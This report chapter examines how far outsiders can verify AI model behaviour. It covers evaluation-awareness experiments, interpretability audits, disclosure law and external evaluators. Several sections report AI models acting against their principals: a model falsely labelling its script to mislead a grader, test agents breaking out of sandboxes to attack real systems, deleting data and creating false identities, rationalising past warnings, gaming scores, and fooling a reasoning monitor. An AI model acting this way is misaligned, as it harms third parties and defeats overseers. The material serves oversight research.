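Developers cannot reliably tell whether a model is treating a task as a test by counting how often it writes that it suspects one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (optional notes in a program about what kind of data it handles) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. A 7% gap between test-like and ordinary tasks remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65%. The experiment shows that a model can stop mentioning a test and still act on it, but because the habit was harmless and deliberately planted, it doesn't reveal how often ordinary models behave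 this way.

### Suppressing the suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

In 2025 Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uncovered misbehaviour that its ordinary tests had not shown. It used the same general method on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the latter released in February 2026.

By then Anthropic had another reason to look beyond the text its models write. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes a test in which a model has to complete a secret harmful task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its written reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time.

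The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 would behave worse if it did not think it was in a test. They recorded its activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing" and one describing an AI having a conversation, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them four directions related to evaluation awareness. They made control directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They then steered against each direction while the model took Anthropic's usual alignment tests. They steered at a strength of about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, roughly the most they could use without garbling the model's output.

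Only suppressing the contrast between testing and conversation made much difference. It moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The resulting rate was above the ordinary rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below Sonnet 4.5's. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whatever the researchers suppressed. Scores on a biology test did not change either, so there was no sign that the model had been holding back.

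Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, in which case the steering removed a defence that would also work in real use. Only the first explanation would justify stronger safeguards, but the experiment cannot show which is correct. Measuring the same direction on misuse attempts in live traffic would help distinguish them.

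The reassuring result on blackmail is also weaker than it looks. The researchers applied an activation oracle to 50 random positions in each blackmail transcript and, as in the tests of natural language autoencoders, counted the model as aware if any reading suggested it. By this measure, the rate of unspoken awareness was very high without steering and remained fairly high with it, even though steering almost eliminated the written suspicions. The model may therefore have refrained from blackmail partly because it still recognised the test. However, counting a single positive reading out of 50 as awareness exaggerates the rate, so the true rate could be a good deal lower.

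Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that natural language autoencoders had also revealed, during this audit, that the model was aware of being evaluated without saying so. But on the blackmail test, the autoencoders' descriptions missed suspicions that the model had put in writing, so neither tool reliably measures how often a model suspects it is being tested.

None of this changed the decision to release Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that none of the issues it had found reached concerning levels and released the model under the safeguards it had already planned for models of this capability. In its sabotage risk report that month, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence for the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment. The others included sabotage tests and exercises with model organisms.

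### Two oddities traced to their causes

The same audit had a more practical success with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user's message that mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", suggesting that the word was not the cause.

Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user's true first language as Russian, even before it reached the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in four other transcripts, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired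 a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, which would train the model to detect signs of a hidden native language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

A search for prompts with replies in a different language would have found the same examples without interpretability, but somebody had to think of running it, and the descriptions suggested where to look. This is a good use for a tool that often gets details wrong, because the training data could confirm or refute the guess.

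The other case concerned whether the model had deceived a user. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. It may have planned to mislead the user about the tool, or it may have just relied on its own answer.

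The descriptions suggested that the model answered 491 because it had worked out that number before calling the tool and later went back to it. An attribution graph, which traces how active features lead to an output, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's 492. The two methods have different weaknesses but agreed on where the answer came from. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer. The absence of earlier signs of deception is weaker evidence, because these descriptions often omit things the model represents.

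### A false label in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was more capable than Opus 4.6 and worked with less supervision. One of its training tasks prohibited macros, which are small programs that automate steps. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not.

Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, but not why the model had written it. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was reasoning about how a grader would mark the task and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader. None of that reasoning appeared in its output, so from the text alone, the line could have been left over from an earlier draft that did follow the rule.

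The description is plausible, but a language model given only the macro and the false line might well have described the same motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions affect behaviour, but they did so on a toy problem with Opus 4.6, not on this transcript. The finding is a serious lead, but it doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In its risk report, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released so far, but noted that it sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The evidence from the model's activations did not stop the release and was not the stated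 reason for limiting it.

### Hugging Face: investigators without the model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

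METR and Redwood Research worked from transcripts and could not query the main model, so they couldn't interrupt it to ask what it was doing, or change a line of a transcript to see whether it would act differently. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Transcripts are better evidence here than in most incidents, because agents that work together have to tell one another their plans in words, and hundreds of them left a record. But METR was still inferring a motive from what the agents wrote, and two weeks later Anthropic withdrew the same kind of inference about its own models.

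### Anthropic changes its mind

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

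Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into strangers' systems after its practice target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its task, downloaded user data, and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they believed this. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that claim and acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs solely from what they had written.

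By then it had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. This led to a search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### What Mythos 5 knew

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. If it believed this, better isolation of the test environment would fix most of the problem, but if it knew that its targets were real, the fault was in the model itself.

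Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the long transcript kept it from doing so.

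The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not see its answer (27% of cases, compared with 13%).

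The replays are more persuasive than these answers, which are self-reports. The researchers restarted from the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead because it mistakenly believed the network was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it much more often.

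A blunter correction did work. When a line in the preceding output stated that the machine was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used its original route to publish the package. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. The possibility of harming real people therefore did affect Mythos 5's behavior, but it carried on unless the evidence left no room for doubt, which could reasonably be called reckless.

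The model also tended to continue what it was already doing. Without a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, it never stopped. The reminder stopped it in 90% of replays when placed immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier. The insurer could therefore repeat the payment limit just before each payment instead of stating it once at the start of a long session.

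### What the activations added

Anthropic then looked for signs that Mythos 5 represented doubts it did not write down. One tool was the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Natural language autoencoders gave a stronger signal. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had an autoencoder description indicating that it was real, though nothing in the nearby text said so.

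A possible innocent explanation for the 19% is that the autoencoder's verbalizer was judging an isolated piece of evidence itself instead of reporting a doubt that Mythos 5 had. The verbalizer was built from a copy of the model, and it was in much the same position as the separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw one tool result at a time and called most of them real. Running the verbalizer on the activations of a model that really was in a convincing simulation would show how often it wrongly reports that things are real.

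Some descriptions also suggested that the model may have been rationalising. When researchers asked follow-up questions and Mythos 5 replied that its actions were harmless, 103 of 2,430 replies (4%) had repeated descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these may just summarise the text accurately, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

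Anthropic considers the white-box results inconclusive on their own and places most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting those. That ranking seems to trust self-reports too much, given that Mythos 5 contradicted itself when pressed. The replays are the best evidence in the assessment because they compare the same model under different conditions and don't depend on its honesty. But the researchers simulated some of the tool results in the replays, and each replay starts with a model that has already been misbehaving.

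### Different faults in the other models

The replays also separated the three incidents, which had looked alike in July.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its target | Simulated | Simulated, until near the end | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Share of evidence it recognised as real at the time | 1% | 31% | Not measured |
| Share that separate copies judged to be real | 79% | 66% | Not measured |
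| What stopped it in replays | A flat statement that the machine was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A notice that access was forbidden |
| What its activations added | Weak signs of unspoken doubt | Weak signs of rationalisation | No analysis reported |

The internal research model did at least investigate. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and eventually stopped when it recognised a company's name. Stopping may have been luck rather than good judgement, because when researchers replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays. When they gave it permission to abandon an impossible task, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target, so part of the problem was that the original instructions gave no such permission.

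The model's activations added little. When asked whether it would attack a target it knew to be real, the model said it would not in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. Ten of the 210 replies showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in replies where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison covered only the remaining 15 replies, it proves little, because even at the same rate of 10 in 210, a sample of 15 would show no signs about half the time.

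Opus 4.7 had misjudged what it was authorised to do. Its reasoning described the company as real, and extra evidence that it was real made little difference. The model took some action against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with the extra evidence. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless browsing. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic could establish this without examining the model's activations.

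The early version of Opus 4.6 seems the least worrying. It accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake kept it from doing so. Anthropic has assessed this case in less depth.

Across the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence. This makes malice unlikely, but it leaves biased reasoning and recklessness, two faults Anthropic had seen before in milder forms.

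### What Anthropic did about it

The investigation also exposed a failure in the release process. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Inspecting a model's activations cannot reveal how it behaves in a situation nobody has put it in.

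Anthropic has since added such tests to its pre-release routine, strengthened its monitoring and isolation, and set conditions for outside partners that run models without safeguards. It found no single cause in the training data, though more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. Because of this evaluation awareness, the test can't show whether they would make the same excuse on the real internet, and it may overstate the danger.

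### The incident in AISI's own test

On 28 July, in a separate incident, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems, and staff found that Mythos 5 had submitted harmful code to a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against outsiders, including the creation of false identities. AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

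AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. The attack had failed, but according to Kumari, Mythos 5 started it in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that attacks were no less frequent when AISI explicitly told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model often acknowledged that an attack would do harm and then carried it out.

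This is harder to excuse as confusion than the earlier incident, where a plain statement that the machine was real stopped the original plan. The two investigations used different tasks, wording and points in a long transcript, any of which could explain the different results. Until the cause is known, operators should not assume that a clear warning will stop the model.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

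OpenAI claims that its reasoning monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day earlier in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July, so a day's warning could have prevented much of it. But the claim concerns an attack that OpenAI already knew about. To judge whether the monitor would be useful, a deployer would also need to know how often it raises false alarms.

Anthropic's results are a reason for caution. When the company ran its new monitors for written reasoning on transcripts of its own incidents, they missed the worst one. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real because the model had argued for it so persistently. AISI likewise concluded from its own incident that faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look innocent to anyone who relies on that reasoning.

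Other defences did better. The cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that screen its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without such safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says its new live monitors also catch the behaviour reliably. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these results to an interpretability tool that reads the model's motives.

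### Who checks the findings

Nearly all the evidence from model internals in these releases and incidents comes from Anthropic, which used its own tools to study its own models. OpenAI has published research on the features behind emergent misalignment, and Google DeepMind on the probes used as safeguards for Gemini. Both are useful, but neither explains how evidence from activations affected a decision to release a particular model or the conclusions about a particular incident.

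To its credit, Anthropic has reported findings that reflect badly on it and has withdrawn its July claim. It has also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's account of what the model wrote, but they can't rerun the model's activations without its weights.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR can read further transcripts and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with it. Access for others has narrowed in at least one case. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not give AISI the successor to Mythos 5 to test before its September release, although similar American organisations received it. Anthropic had not explained the decision by the time of publication.

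## What can a deployer find out without access to the model's internals?

A company that calls a model through an API has less information about the model than METR or AISI has. It can keep its own inputs and the model's outputs, run the same inputs again, and read whatever the developer publishes.

### What the API returns

A typical response contains the model's text, any tool calls, a count of the tokens used and the name of the model. It usually leaves out the chain of thought. According to their documentation, OpenAI gives customers a summary of the reasoning from its reasoning models, and Anthropic does the same for its Claude 4 models, using a second model to write the summary. Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens, including those they can't read.

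A summary of a model's reasoning can omit a cause that appears in the full reasoning. Suppose the word "drip" makes the model refuse some claims. The word appears in the full reasoning for 40% of those refusals, and the summary keeps it in 70% of those cases. A claims manager who reads only the summaries then sees the word in just 28% of the refusals it caused. Summaries can expose crude errors, such as a misread date, but a factor's absence from a summary is poor evidence that it had no influence.

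Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal how it reached an answer. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had no access to the chain of thought when it examined OpenAI's o1, so it had to ask the model to summarise its reasoning. OpenAI's system card included the warning that nobody could be sure these summaries reflected the model's underlying reasoning.

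Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, though often not for reasoning models. If a model must answer "pay" or "refuse" immediately, a probability of 0.52 for "refuse" suggests that a person should check the claim. If the model first writes a page of reasoning that ends "so the exclusion applies", the probability of "refuse" will be close to 1 even if the reasoning raised doubts earlier. In that case, running the claim ten times and counting the refusals is more informative.

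Developers have a commercial reason to restrict even these numbers, because they can reveal parts of the model. A model computes its scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens by multiplying a vector of perhaps 8,000 numbers by a fixed matrix. The score vectors therefore vary in only about 8,000 independent directions, however many prompts a customer sends, and the customer can count those directions to learn the size of the model's internal vectors. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this fact, together with an option for raising the scores of chosen tokens, to recover the full output matrices of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20.

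Written reasoning is valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on it. OpenAI hides it for this reason and to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who has them can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

A deployer can more easily track changes to the model. Developers usually offer both fixed version names and aliases that move to newer releases, and they announce retirement dates. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. The insurer should call a fixed version and record its name with every decision. It could also rerun 500 old claims each week. If two runs of the same version normally differ on 15 claims and this week's run differs from an earlier one on 45, something has probably changed, perhaps in the software around the model.

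### How to read a system card

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, is good to practise on because it is unusually open about its limits. Still, a published critique argues that some of its reassurances are stronger than the evidence supports.

A customer should first check which product each figure describes. Opus 4.8 avoided helping with 97.98% of single harmful requests through the API and 99.17% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, so the failure rate was about 2.4 times as high on the API. The model had also become worse in some conversations about mental health, mainly on the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Anthropic reduced the problem on claude.ai by strengthening the system prompt. API customers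 write their own system prompts, so they do not get this fix automatically.

Averages can hide the result that matters most to a particular buyer. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between two earlier models across all its tests of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model processes. But when the model operated a computer and the attacker could make 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be only about 0.4%, but that could be enough for an attacker who can send hundreds of invoices. If the insurer's agent works on a desktop, this result should count for more than the refusal rate.

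High refusal rates can be misleading. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic itself made this point in a November 2026 paper. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well but may fail someone who needs help, and a model that refuses once may comply after several follow-up questions.

In a related example from the card, accuracy on social-bias questions with a clear answer fell from 88% to 81% to 72% over successive models. When Opus 4.8 got one wrong, it almost always said the answer could not be determined, although the text stated it. Anthropic regards this as harmless caution, but the same mistake about a plumber's report that a pipe split overnight would do harm, so the insurer should test for it.

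Comparisons with other models need checking too. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, but Anthropic discounted those results. Anthropic had also reworded one of its danger thresholds, which used to cover models that could help people make and use chemical or biological weapons and now covers models that can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that falls short of the new threshold might have reached the old one.

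The judges are another weak point. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts, and a variant of it was one of two investigators in about 2,600 audit sessions. Anthropic checked whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's, but that check would not reveal errors that the judge shares with the model it judges. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in its November paper that judges can overlook harmful details or prefer longer answers. Even if perfect judges found no failures of some kind in 2,600 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.12%, which would mean up to 23 failures a day at 20,000 documents a day.

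For each result, a reader can ask who else could confirm it.

| Result in the Opus 4.8 card | Who outside Anthropic can check it |
|---|---|
| Avoided harm in 97.98% of single harmful requests on the API | Customers, roughly, with test requests that the terms of use allow |
| Told tests from real use with 79% accuracy | AISI, which measured it |
| Wrote about satisfying a grader, against the task's intent, in about 0.1% of training episodes | Only someone with the training transcripts |
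| Represented a grader in its activations in about 5% of sampled episodes | Only someone with the transcripts and the weights |

The last two figures describe training, so they may not hold for the finished model. Anthropic also found activations suggesting that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of episodes, though some of these were benign. That is higher than the 0.1% found in the written reasoning, but the two figures are based on different definitions of the behaviour.

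No card can cover every customer's use. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wants models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test", as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports. OpenAI now also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, but their findings depend on their methods and resources and don't show how often misbehaviour occurs in real use. Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests.

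### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much companies disclose. Its 2025 edition scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. The average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

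The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't reflect only changes in companies' behaviour. A company earns points for disclosing facts, including unflattering ones, so a high score doesn't mean that its model is safe. The index is therefore most useful to a buyer as a list of questions for suppliers.

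### What the law requires, and who gets to read it

Legal duties could fill some of these gaps, but much of what developers must disclose goes to regulators.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Instructions, accuracy and known limits, to deployers | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
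| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Notice to affected workers and to people about whom it makes certain decisions | Same dates |
| Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Technical documents to authorities on request; a shorter set to companies that build on the model; a summary of training content to the public | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
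| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework and model reports to the public; serious incidents to the state | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Safety framework to the public; serious incidents to the state | 1 January 2027 |

An EU amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk dates. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53.

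Under Article 53, "providers" who build a model into their own AI system have a right to documentation. An insurer that builds a claims agent on a model and runs it under its own name is probably both such a provider and a deployer. If it buys a finished agent from a software firm, the software firm has this right, and the insurer should ask for a contract term that gives it the documents.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, has a standard form for this information. The form shows which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model. Signatories agree to answer those companies' requests for information within 14 days in normal circumstances. The most informative document is the safety and security model report, in which the developer of a model with systemic risk explains its tests and why it considers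 the remaining risk acceptable. That report goes to the AI Office, and customers may see at most a summary.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Korbak and colleagues (2025) asked developers to measure and report the monitorability of their models' written reasoning, and that under the Code these reports go to the AI Office. A regulator may therefore know more about a model's monitorability than a company that relies on the model.

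The reports California requires are public, but they cover catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, so they would not help the insurer judge how accurately a model applies an exclusion. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it does not require an independent audit.

### Explaining one decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, people cannot rely on having it before December 2027.

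The burst-pipe claimant probably won't have this right, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes public benefits, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. If the insurer fully automates its claims decisions, EU data-protection law may still require it to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

The methods in earlier chapters would add little to such an explanation. Attribution graphs often fail even on short prompts, and natural language autoencoders produce made-up details. A perfect list of active neurons would still be the wrong kind of answer for someone who wants to know which policy term the insurer applied and which facts it relied on.

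In a February 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company doesn't meet its duty to explain the decision by handing over a complex formula. The court suggested that the company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. An API customer can find this out by experiment if the model version it used is still available.

Suppose the insurer runs the refused claim 40 times as it stands and 40 times with "drip" replaced by "leak". The model refuses 34 times in the original condition and 9 times in the other:

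effect = 34/40 − 9/40 = 0.85 − 0.225 ≈ 0.63

The margin of error is about 0.17 either way, so the word clearly matters. This doesn't prove that the word caused the original refusal, but it is better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards. The claims manager also learns what to fix. But someone has to think of the word first, and an interpretability tool could help a host find candidates.

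A better solution is to make less of the decision depend on the model. The model could extract the date of the damage, the cause the plumber gave and the sentence that supports each. Ordinary software would then apply the policy terms, and a person would check any refusal. The insurer could explain almost all of that decision from its own records. Staff still couldn't see how the model extracted a fact, but they could check the fact against the document.

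The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, takes a similarly practical view in its August 2025 opinion on AI uses outside the Act's high-risk list. It expects insurers to be able to explain results meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to the person receiving it. Where a system is hard to explain, insurers can compensate with other measures, such as closer human oversight. This seems right for claims handling, as long as the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the model.

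### Evaluators inside OpenAI

A customer that cannot check a developer's claims can look to an outside evaluator who has. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to be embedded at the developer. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, and Apollo thinks such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

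On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
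| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI expects public reporting, with confidential material held back |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks; a handful of models, full chains of thought and selected tests | Public report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
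| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to find and correct faults | Interpretability staff working with OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's embedded researchers can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it.

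Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can ask for redactions, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the evaluators can see. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but others with no such dispute agree that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and that Goodfire's work closely resembles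 contracting. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the terms as a retreat.

In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering one part of one model's training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access while talks were still under way. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and its monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

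The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised, but the pilots could still produce better evidence than customers have had. METR and its colleagues spent six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whereas Apollo has six people for four months. However, examining one training run cannot establish whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards anywhere inside the company, which is one of the claims Apollo is supposed to assess. When the reports appear, deployers should first check what the evaluators asked for and did not get.

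Outsiders can also test released models without the developer's permission. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a public tracker by Gray Swan, a security start-up. In 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for the tests itself and controls the conclusions. However, it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Such comparisons can help a customer choose a model, but they don't explain the behaviour they measure.

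### What hosting open weights gains and costs

The insurer could avoid many of these restrictions by hosting an open-weight model. It would get the full chain of thought, if the model writes one, and could build a probe or steer the model to test an explanation. No supplier could retire or alter the insurer's version, so if a claimant sued three years later, the insurer could run the same weights on the same file.

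An insurer that used an open-source model for its claims agent would still not know much about the training data, and it might have a right to fewer documents. The AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from supplying technical documentation under Article 53 unless the model poses systemic risk, though they must still publish a summary of the training content. If the insurer fine-tunes the model, the European Commission's guidelines treat it as the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. A claims agent is very unlikely to need that much.

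Security may be the largest drawback of open models. In Gray Swan's tests, they were generally more vulnerable to hidden instructions than closed ones. The worst, an Nvidia model, had a 94.3% chance of being compromised across 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. This matters to an insurer whose agent processes invoices from strangers. But the differences between individual models matter more than whether a model is open or closed, since two closed models had the highest rates of gaming the score in the same tracker.

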